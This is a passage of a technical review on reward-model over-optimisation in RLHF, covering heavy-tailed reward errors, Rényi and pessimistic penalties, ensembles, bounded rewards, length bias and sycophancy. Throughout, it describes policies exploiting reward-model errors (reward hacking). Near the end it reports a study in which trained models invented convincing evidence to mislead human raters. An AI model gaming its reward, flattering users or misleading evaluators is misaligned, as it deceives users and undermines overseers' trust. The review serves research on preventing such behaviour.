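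Kwa and colleagues show with an example that light-tailed error alone doesn't ensure that selecting for high scores finds high-value answers. True value is again a standard Gaussian. Answers with a true value between −1 and 1 get a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers are scored correctly. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But a score above 6 requires either a one-in-a-billion answer or a middling answer with a large positive error, and the second is far more common. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value of the selected answers tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, because the middling answers closest to 1 need the smallest errors to pass. Their point still holds, since almost all the answers selected at a high enough threshold are middling.

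Optimisation becomes harmful in this example if the unreliable scores belong to poor answers, with true values between −3 and −1, and everything else stays the same.

| Keep answers scoring above | Average true value |
|---|---|
| No selection | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1.0 |

In the example, true value rises, peaks and then falls below its starting point, much like an over-optimisation curve, even though every error is Gaussian. If error and true value were independent, selection could never push the average true value below 0, regardless of how heavy the tails were.

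Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation, even though the reward models Kwa's group tested looked light-tailed. Kwa's group also allows that OpenAI's models may have had heavy-tailed errors. I find no measurement that settles the question, because nobody has published the joint distribution of error and true value for OpenAI's models.

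### What samples of reward scores look like

The three researchers tested two open reward models, Starling 7B and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Because true value is unknown, they measured the score and treated a light-tailed score as strong evidence of a light-tailed error. A heavy-tailed error could produce a light-tailed score only if true value cancelled it out, which they consider unusual.

The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly Gaussian, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts are a more relevant test than random tokens because a policy starts from a model that writes sentences.

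*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) found similar tails on mathematics problems. Li, Qian and Mou took partial answers to problems from AIME 2024, an American competition, had a small Llama model complete each one 5,000 times, and scored the results with a Skywork reward model. The full distributions were often skewed, but a Gaussian curve fitted the top 20% of scores closely. It explained 99.6% and 99.9% of the variation in that range in the two main examples, and the paper shows nine more cases.

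Their search method relies on this regularity. It generates several openings of 100 tokens, completes each one a modest number of times and fits a Gaussian to the highest scores. It uses the fit to predict the best score each opening would reach with many more attempts, then uses the remaining budget on the most promising opening. With 1,000 samples per problem, the small Llama model reached a total score of 120.2 on AIME 2024, against 92.9 for ordinary best-of-n. Li and colleagues treat the reward model's score as the goal, so the gain could reflect errors in that score as well as better mathematics. They leave the errors of imperfect reward models to future work.

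### What a sample cannot show

A sample of 16,000 texts provides little information about outputs much rarer than one in 16,000. Suppose one output in a million belongs to some odd class, such as a particular kind of gibberish, whose errors have the tail $t^{-2}$, while all other errors are Gaussian. A sample of 16,000 would miss this class 98% of the time, and the scores would then look Gaussian. Yet the policy from the earlier example would still gain about 2,000, and its KL would rise only from 0.020 to 0.034 nats. Making the dangerous outputs a million times rarer adds little protection because the KL depends on the logarithm of their rarity.

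Optimisation pushes a policy towards these outputs, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for them directly. They adapted a method for finding jailbreak prompts and ran it for 1,000 steps to find token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored only 2.24, and its probability under the Llama model was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score. Best-of-n reaches the same KL with about 1.7 million samples. This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in Starling, but it comes from one search method on one model, and Kwa and colleagues say that they cannot rule out higher scores elsewhere.

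### Rényi penalties

If heavy-tailed scores did arise, a different penalty could make them expensive. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

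As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders raise the probability ratio to a power before averaging, so one output that becomes a billion times more likely dominates the result. In the example with errors above one million, the order-2 divergence is $\log(0.001^2/10^{-12}+1)\approx 13.8$, while the KL is 0.02. Moving the errors further into the tail lowers the KL but not the order-2 divergence, which stays at 13.8 in every row of the earlier table.

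The penalty also changes the optimal policy. Under KL with $\tau=1$, the policy multiplies an answer's probability under the starting model by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, so nine extra points make the factor about 8,000 times larger. Under the order-2 penalty, the factor grows only in proportion to how far the score exceeds a threshold, and answers below the threshold get zero probability.

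Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds the gain in proxy score when the error's tails shrink at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$, for some positive $\theta$. This condition includes heavy tails such as $e^{-\sqrt t}$ but excludes power laws. For the tail $t^{-2}$, limiting the divergence of order 2 does not bound the gain, because a policy that spreads its changes over many sizes of error can still increase its score without limit, though very slowly. Limiting the divergence of any order above 2 does bound it. The theorem rules out unlimited inflation of the proxy score but does not guarantee that true value will rise.

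Best-of-n has a related safeguard, since it cannot make any answer more than $n$ times as likely. With the tail $t^{-2}$, best-of-1,000 gives an average error of about 56 at a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, while an unrestricted policy can reach 2,000 at only 0.02 nats.

Zhang and colleagues had to create heavy tails to test the penalty, because open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They raised the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10, kept its sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the result. A stronger reward model provided the gold score. This score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and mostly levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. The pattern was the same when they added heavy-tailed noise to the scores instead of raising them to a power.

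Besides fattening the tail, raising scores to the power 8 almost removes differences among ordinary answers from the training signal, because a score of 2 becomes 256 while a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. The comparison also used the same penalty coefficient for every order of Rényi divergence. Since this divergence never decreases as the order rises, the higher orders penalised any given policy at least as strongly as the lower ones, and some of their stability may come from a stricter penalty.

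A second experiment attacked a reward model directly, without modifying its scores. It fed a policy's token IDs, without the prompt, straight into a Skywork reward model with a different vocabulary, and used reinforcement learning to search for high-scoring sequences. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than a Gaussian's, and a separate reward model's rating of the decoded text rose and then fell. Rényi penalties reduced both effects, most strongly at order 4.

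This is the closest evidence that optimisation can produce heavier tails than ordinary sampling reveals. But a tail can be heavier than Gaussian without being heavy-tailed, as an exponential tail is. The scores also came from the policy during attack training, while the theorem of Kwa and colleagues concerns the starting model's outputs. A normal chatbot pipeline would pass readable text and the prompt to the reward model, which would block the method this attack used.

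## Do heavy-tailed or multimodal losses reduce over-optimisation?

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether heavy-tailed or multimodal losses reduce over-optimisation. A direct test would train reward models with the same data and network but different likelihood losses, then track a gold reward while optimising a policy against each model. Published experiments leave out at least one of these steps. For example, the adaptive loss for comparisons raised the true return of simulated robots, but it is neither heavy-tailed nor multimodal.

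The experiment closest in design to a test of this question is by Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They used ArmoRM as the gold model, trained reward models on the same 51,200 examples with five losses, and tracked the gold reward while optimising policies against two of the reward models. None of the five losses is heavy-tailed or multimodal, but adding a Cauchy link to this setup would be a small change.

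That test would require adding noise to the gold model's labels, which otherwise contain no errors for a robust loss to correct. It would also require several reward models per loss, because models trained in the same way can differ in how easily they are over-optimised. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports such variation among reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on labels without noise. Best-of-n selection did not over-optimise against the model with the highest validation loss, but it did against some models with lower losses. A loss that predicts held-out labels better may therefore not improve the policy.

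### Bad labels and unfamiliar answers

A heavy-tailed loss could help if bad labels teach the reward model a pattern that a policy can exploit. Suppose a padded, poor answer deserves a 1, and nine in ten raters give it that score, but the tenth is in a hurry and gives every long answer a 4. A reward model trained with squared error would score the answer at 1.3, so the policy would gain 0.3 points by padding. With a Cauchy loss of unit scale, the score would be 1.03, which removes about nine-tenths of the incentive. A mixture likelihood could model the hurried raters' scores as a separate peak, but its mean would still be 1.3.

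Heavy-tailed or multimodal losses may not reduce over-optimisation, because policies exploit answers unlike the training data. A likelihood loss measures errors only on answers that people have judged. If nobody has judged an answer that repeats the same compliment forty times, its score depends on how the network extrapolates, and no loss corrects it. Gao and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on labels without errors, and policies still over-optimised against them.

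A different loss can still change how a network extrapolates, but it could do so harmfully. A Cauchy link stretches the margins of lopsided pairs, and Zhang and colleagues found that heavier-tailed scores make over-optimisation worse under a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues showed that the tail of the error matters too, by simulating best-of-n with random true values and errors for n up to 65,536. True value kept rising when the errors were Gaussian, but in five of the six cases with lognormal or Student-t errors, it began to fall at an n of 100 to 1,000. There seems to be no published measurement of whether training with a Student-t loss makes the model's errors lighter-tailed.

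### Turning a distribution into a pessimistic reward

A predicted distribution affects the policy only through the single reward computed from it. Using the mean as that reward discards information about the distribution's peaks and spread.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that uses the whole distribution. They imagine an opponent who replaces the predicted distribution $p$ with a worse one, $Q$, and pays for the change:

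$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

The smaller $\beta$ is, the more cheaply the opponent can move probability towards low rewards. Suppose the possible rewards are $r_i$, with probabilities $p_i$ under $p$ and $q_i$ under $Q$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $q_i$ to zero, while keeping their sum at 1, gives $q_i=p_ie^{-r_i/\beta}/Z$, where $Z=\sum_i p_ie^{-r_i/\beta}$. It follows that $\beta\log(q_i/p_i)=-r_i-\beta\log Z$. When this goes back into the first equation, the average reward cancels and leaves

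$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

For a very large $\beta$ the formula gives the mean reward, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it gives the lowest possible reward. If $p$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it simplifies to $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

The table shows both versions applied to an answer whose reward is 2 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

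| $\beta$ | Exact pessimistic reward | Gaussian approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At $\beta=1$, the opponent raises the probability of −2 from 20% to 93%, and the Gaussian approximation penalises the answer too little because it ignores the distribution's long lower tail. At $\beta=0.25$ it penalises the answer far too much, giving a value of −3.92, which is below the lowest reward the answer could get. Hahami and colleagues describe the same problem in an ensemble of ten reward models where two give an answer a low score. They still recommend the Gaussian version as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate a distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance.

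With the exact formula and $\beta=1$, the joke's reward falls from 1.6 to 0.50 and the dull answer's only from 1.6 to 1.48, so a policy would now prefer the dull one. A learned width would be enough to get that ordering. A multi-peaked head gives the policy a noticeably different reward than a Gaussian head does only when the pessimism is strong relative to the spread. In the earlier pair of answers, both with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, equal numbers of raters gave one answer a 1 or a 3, while the other's ratings had a single peak at 2. At $\beta=1$ their pessimistic rewards are 1.57 and 1.52, and a Gaussian head gives 1.5 for both. At $\beta=0.25$ their rewards are 1.17 and 0.67, and a Gaussian head gives 0 for both.

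Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ to the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty, so that developers have one fewer setting to tune. They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and could differ. Some developers use a KL coefficient as small as 0.005, at which the Gaussian formula would subtract 100 times the variance. The exact formula would give a score close to the worst-case reward, so a 1% chance of a reward of −2 would lower an answer's score to about −1.98.

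The mathematics also doesn't require pessimism. The same paper gives a Bayesian argument for $\beta\log\mathbb E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which adds a bonus for uncertainty and scores the answer in the table at 1.78 when $\beta=1$. Hahami and colleagues choose the pessimistic version because the goal is to stop a policy from exploiting errors. They give a derivation but no experiments.

### Heavy tails and the wrong kind of uncertainty

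The exponential formula fails for heavy-tailed distributions such as the Student-t. As $r$ falls, $e^{-r/\beta}$ grows faster than the probability of such a low reward shrinks, so its average is infinite and every answer gets a pessimistic reward of minus infinity. A finite sample hides this because its average is always finite, but the result then depends almost entirely on the lowest reward in the sample.

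Hahami and colleagues recommend measures based on quantiles for such cases, such as the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. For a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and unit scale, the 5% quantile is 2.35 below the centre and the average of the worst 5% is 3.87 below it. For a Cauchy distribution that average is infinite, so only the quantile can be used.

Using a rating likelihood for pessimism has a more basic problem. Hahami and colleagues want the variance to measure the reward model's lack of information about an answer, but mixture and quantile heads mostly learn how much raters disagree. A model may correctly predict that 60% of people dislike a joke, and penalising the joke for this disagreement does not reduce over-optimisation. An answer unlike any in the training data could also receive a narrow distribution centred on a high rating, because the network extrapolates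 the width as well as the centre.

### PURM with and without its penalty

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, changed the likelihood and then followed the policy's quality through training. Their model, PURM, predicts a Gaussian reward for each answer and learns from comparisons. The probability of preferring one answer is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over both Gaussians:

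$$P(y_1\text{ preferred})=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\right],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(\mu_1-\mu_2,\;\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2).$$

A wide spread reduces the effect of a contradicting label. If the means contradict a label by 5, the loss is 5.0 when $z$ has no spread and about 1.2 when its standard deviation is 10. PURM can therefore give less weight to surprising labels, somewhat as a heavy-tailed loss does, although its distributions are light-tailed and have one peak.

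Sun and colleagues then subtract a penalty of $\lambda u$ from the mean reward, where $u$ is the average overlap between the answer's Gaussian and those of other recent answers. They trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B on four public datasets and used them to train a 3-billion-parameter policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's and judged which were better. The table gives the policy's highest win rate and the number of training steps taken to reach it. Its win rate before PPO training was 14.6%.

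| Reward | Steps to the peak | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five Bradley–Terry models, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five models, lowest score | 896 | 50.3% |
| Five models, mean minus half the variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM with penalty, $\lambda=10$ | 960 | 54.7% |

PURM's performance peaks latest and highest, but it performed about as well as plain Bradley–Terry when Sun and colleagues set its uncertainty penalty to zero. That ablation is the best available evidence on the likelihood alone, and it suggests that learning a distribution has little effect unless the policy's reward uses it. It is only one comparison, with a Gaussian likelihood and an automated judge, so it can't rule out a benefit from Student-t or mixture losses.

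The gain from the penalty is less certain than it appears in the table. Sun and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ for PURM but took the ensemble's variance weight from earlier work. Setting $\lambda$ to 50 stopped the policy from learning a stable strategy. A penalty can also delay the peak by slowing the policy down, although that wouldn't explain a higher peak. All the step counts are multiples of 64, so PURM's peak may be only one evaluation later than the ensembles'.

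It is also unclear why the overlap penalty works. If all other answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then with $\lambda=10$ an ordinary answer with the same mean and spread gets the full penalty of 10. An answer with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 hardly overlaps with the others, so its penalty is almost zero. With the same mean of 10, an answer would need a standard deviation of about 10 to get a penalty of even 3.5. The formula therefore barely penalises an answer that PURM scores confidently and far too highly, which is the kind over-optimisation tends to find. Sun and colleagues show that average overlap is higher on maths, legal, Chinese and Japanese data than on ordinary chat, so PURM can detect some unfamiliar material. Penalising the standard deviation directly gave a worse policy than penalising overlap.

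### QRM and DRM as rewards for a policy

Dorka used his quantile model, QRM, to train two policies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One policy's reward was the mean of QRM's distribution. The other's was the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$, a risk-averse utility that depends mostly on the distribution's low end. With $\lambda=1/\beta$, this utility ranks answers exactly as the pessimistic reward does, because it is the same formula without the final logarithm.

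The risk-averse policy had higher 5% to 25% reward quantiles and about the same mean reward. But these were all QRM's own estimates, and a policy that had learned to exploit QRM's errors would also have had higher quantiles, so the experiment provides no evidence about over-optimisation.

In one of two tests of their diffusion model, DRM, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO on about 63,000 prompts, using each of three reward models in turn. GPT-4.1 graded the results.

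| Policy | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| Trained on ArmoRM | 71.5 | 1.0 |
| Trained on FsfairX | 73.6 | 1.3 |
| Trained on DRM | 74.8 | 2.0 |

DRM leads FsfairX by 1.2 points on MT-Bench. The policy's reward was DRM's usual average, so the policy never received the separate peaks, and any advantage came from a better mean. The results also cover only the finished policies, so they don't show whether quality had been higher earlier in training, or whether another thousand steps would have made one policy much worse but not another.

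In the second test, Wang and colleagues selected answers by ranking candidates on the mean of DRM's samples minus 0.4 times their standard deviation. This penalty raised accuracy by 0.06 to 0.18 points on PPE's questions with checkable answers, and by 0.24 to 0.38 points on RMB. The penalty helped in all nine comparisons, but the gains are tiny, and they don't consistently grow with the number of candidates, as one would expect if the penalty were catching exploited errors. On PPE, the gain was 0.175 points with 16 candidates and 0.160 with 32.

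PPE allows a limited check for over-optimisation, because its answers are objectively right or wrong. Averaged over five tasks, DRM's accuracy kept rising up to 32 candidates, while some other reward models levelled off or declined. Wang and colleagues suggest that DRM may avoid reward hacking. But choosing from 32 candidates produces a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats, whereas Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments went up to 10. DRM's larger head could also explain its lead over ArmoRM here.

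DRM's samples were more useful for deciding when to abstain. Wang and colleagues used them to estimate how likely the runner-up was to be better than the winner, and discarded the 30% of decisions where this was most likely. Accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 2.8 points on PPE and by 4.6 to 7.3 points on RMB. They did not compare this with the obvious alternative of using a single-score model and abstaining whenever its top two scores are close.

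### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble measures uncertainty due to limited training data more directly than a rating likelihood does. Developers train several reward models on the same labels and compare their scores. The scores should be close for answers similar to the training data and diverge for unfamiliar ones, so a wide spread suggests that the reward is unreliable, even if no rater has seen a similar answer.

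*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways to combine the scores. Suppose four models give a strange answer a 3 and the fifth gives it −1. The mean is 2.2, the lowest score is −1, and the mean minus half the variance is 0.92. The pessimistic reward approaches the mean when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is very small. Its Gaussian version at $\beta=1$ is the mean minus half the variance. According to Hahami and colleagues, using the lowest score or subtracting a variance penalty reduced over-optimisation in the original experiments.

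None of the rules helps when all the models make the same mistake. If all five give the answer a 3, its reward is 3 under every rule. Hahami and colleagues cite later work that found such shared mistakes. In that work, using the lowest score sometimes did worse than using the mean because the ensemble was too small or its members were too similar. Small ensembles also estimate the spread poorly. With five members and Gaussian scores, the typical error in the estimated variance is 71% of the true value. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, ensembles of five delayed the peak from 640 to 896 steps but barely changed its height, and they used five times as much compute as one model.

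### Regularising the reward model

A reward model's score is the length of its final hidden state (the vector the network produces for an answer) times the length of the last layer's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the weight vector's length stayed near 1, so Bradley–Terry training widens margins by changing the hidden states. They argue that the growing variation in the hidden states' lengths is the main cause of over-optimisation.

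Their remedy adds a penalty to the usual loss, equal to the square of the average score in each training batch, which pushes that average towards zero. They say that this pulls in outliers, and they give a gradient for each answer that is proportional to its own score, but the derivative of a squared average is the same for every answer in the batch. A pair scored +10 and −10 averages to zero and incurs no penalty, despite its large margin. Over many random batches, the penalty does discourage large differences in average score between prompts, which Bradley–Terry leaves undetermined. That may be why the hidden states varied less in length in their experiments.

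Hong and colleagues report that the penalty made reward models agree better with the gold model on new prompts and on answers from new language models. They call poor agreement in these cases "over-optimisation", though it is closer to ordinary overfitting, since no policy is involved. They also trained policies, and report that the penalised reward model aligned the policy better with the gold model. With larger reward models, the penalty shortened the policy's answers by 40% and raised its win rate by 7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat responses. The shorter answers are encouraging because padding is a common way to exploit a reward model.

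### Bounded rewards

The policy's reward can also be bounded after the reward model is finished. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference as Reward (PAR), which compares each answer's score $r$ with the score $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of a reference answer to the same prompt:

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the policy's answer beats the reference. If the answer's score rises from equal to the reference's to 2 points above it, the reward increases from 0.50 to 0.88. A rise from 5 points above to 30 adds less than 0.01. The bound also rules out catastrophic Goodhart in the reward that the policy receives, however heavy-tailed the original scores are.

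Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 prompts. The table compares the policies at the end of training. Win rates are against the starting model and corrected for length, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
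| One model with the averaged weights of five | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Score rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

With the raw score, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate collapsed. Clipping didn't help, perhaps because its limits follow the running mean upwards as the policy's scores rise. Training the reward model with an $\ell_2$ penalty also ended in a win rate of 0.0%, so regularising the reward model isn't always enough. The collapse with the raw score was partly due to a very weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.005). In a separate comparison, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate.

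PAR mostly prevents the win rate from declining after its peak. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it does little to improve the win rate of the best checkpoint, but it makes it easier to choose when to stop training, because the win rate stays high for longer and is still high when the bounded reward levels off. On another dataset, PPO on raw scores eventually failed with Gemma2 2B, Gemma2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while PAR remained stable. With Qwen3 4B, neither reward led to a collapse. The benefit was also smaller under GRPO, which lacks PPO's critic, a second network that predicts future rewards. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that PAR works partly by keeping extreme scores from destabilising the critic.

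## When are preference labels a poor stand-in for the truth?

A likelihood loss can only fit the labels it is given, and those labels may not record what the developer wants to know. A rater may slip, want something different from other people, read the instructions differently, or make a mistake that most other raters make. Heavy-tailed losses suit slips and mixtures suit sincere differences, but neither corrects a mistake that most raters share.

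### Slips, values, unclear instructions and shared errors

A slip is a rating that the rater would take back if she saw it again. If one of five raters accidentally gives a good answer a 0, a heavy-tailed loss gives that rating almost no weight. A mixture can give the 0 a small separate peak, which the developer then has to leave out when computing the policy's reward. Slips are probably the smaller part of the problem. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites several analyses of language datasets in which most disagreement had systematic causes, such as ambiguity and context, rather than carelessness.

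The two raters who gave the political joke a 4 may simply have liked it, in which case their ratings are not mistakes. A mixture likelihood keeps the peak at 4, while a Cauchy loss nearly erases it.

Unclear instructions can produce the same five ratings. Suppose the developer asked for the joke's "quality", and three raters judged whether it was offensive while two judged whether it was funny. The mixture again has two peaks, and the Cauchy loss fits the ratings from the more common reading of the question. But all five raters might agree that the joke is both funny and offensive. The developer can fix this by asking two questions, but not by changing the loss.

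Suppose a fluent summary of a court case gets the verdict wrong and deserves a 1. Four raters skim it and give it a 4, while the fifth looks up the case and gives it a 1. Fitting a single score with squared error gives 3.4. A Cauchy loss with unit scale gives 3.92, which is further from the truth, because it gives less weight to outliers and the careful rater is the outlier. A mixture keeps her rating as a peak with a fifth of the weight, but the ratings alone do not show which peak is right, and the mean is still 3.4. A heavy-tailed loss therefore helps when most raters are right, as with the slip, but makes the estimate worse when most are wrong.

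Adding raters can also make the majority label more or less accurate, depending on whether each rater is right more than half the time. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of judging an answer correctly, a majority of 101 raters is right 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 2% of the time.

An error that raters share looks like a slight preference in comparison data. Suppose 60% of raters pick the longer of two equally good answers. Bradley–Terry training then gives the longer answer a reward margin of 0.41, and more data only makes that estimate more precise. A symmetric loss increases the margin further.

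### Length bias

A preference for longer answers is the best-documented shared bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews studies of several preference datasets in which annotators tended to choose the longer answer, and reports that RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew in the data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a "consistent but modest" bias towards length in human preferences, and only a weak relationship between an answer's length and its chance of being chosen.

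Even a small bias in the labels can matter once a policy is optimised against the reward model. Raters see a limited range of lengths, but a policy can add another paragraph to every answer, and a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher will raise the reward each time.

Length bias is difficult to remove because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes balancing the lengths in the training data and giving the reward model a separate output for length. Both remedies weakened the link between length and reward, but also lowered overall accuracy on preferences. They more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

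A developer can also put the bias into the likelihood. *BA-DPO* (2026) takes this approach, treating annotators' labels as biased and correcting for it in the model of how they choose. A simple version for length would be

$$P(A\text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta+b\,\ell)}},$$

where $\ell$ is 1 if A is longer and −1 if B is. With $b=0.41$, a 60–40 split in favour of the longer answer implies a true margin of zero. Unlike a heavy-tailed loss, this can overrule a majority. But the comparisons themselves cannot show whether $b$ measures a bias or a reasonable taste for detail. The developer needs outside evidence, for example from pairs in which one answer is a padded copy of the other.

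### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people and preference models often prefer well-written sycophantic answers, according to the summary in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026). This is hard to measure because agreeing with the user is often correct.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore recorded whether the user's claim was valid as well as whether the answer agreed with it. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets. A language-model grader, which had matched human judgements on about 92% of test items, placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer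 did, and how often it agreed less.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When two answers differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is harmless. For valid factual claims, the gaps were +14.5, +14.2 and +4.1 points. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, where agreement is more likely to be a mistake, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

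The size of the shared error therefore depends on how the developer collects labels. Chatbot Arena records votes from users who compare answers on an open platform. HH's crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment's annotators came from five countries and took part in a project on diverse values. These datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so differences between their labels can't be attributed to the instructions alone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that labels in a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model that agreement in general earns reward.

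Yang and colleagues question whether preference labels are the main source of sycophancy. They tested three families of open models at each stage of training, on three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. All three families used DPO or a similar direct method at that stage, so these results do not show what happens when a policy is optimised hard against a separate reward model.

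Earlier findings may conflict partly because studies measured two behaviours as one. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Every base model, trained only to predict text, shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When the user objected to a correct answer, base models largely kept it, while every version with further training gave it up more often. That further training includes imitation of example answers as well as preference training, so preference labels may not be responsible for all of the change.

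Replacing people with an AI judge does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than that of a model trained on matching rubrics that played those values down. They had picked values likely to cause this, and when values were selected at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

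### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of shared error. It tested whether training a model on human approval makes raters easier to fool, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to judge it. In the other, the model wrote a program and raters had ten minutes to test it. The raters, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, received a bonus for correct judgements.

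Two of the three rewards came from reward models trained on human judgements, one on judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. Wen and colleagues lacked the data to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded those that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

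| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The raters spent about as long on each answer as before, so they had not become lazier. When answering questions, the trained model made more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test a rater wrote.

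The programming task shows why a better fit to human labels can be misleading. Passing the two simplest tests correlated more strongly with raters' judgements (0.59) than passing the full set of tests did (0.49). The correlation between two human raters was 0.63. A developer who chose the reward that agreed more with raters would therefore choose the worse one. Training against full correctness instead improved the programs and answers, which misled raters far less often.

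Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code behind these numbers in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. That incentive remains plausible, but the table is weak evidence about how strongly ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people.

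### Four ways to summarise the same ratings

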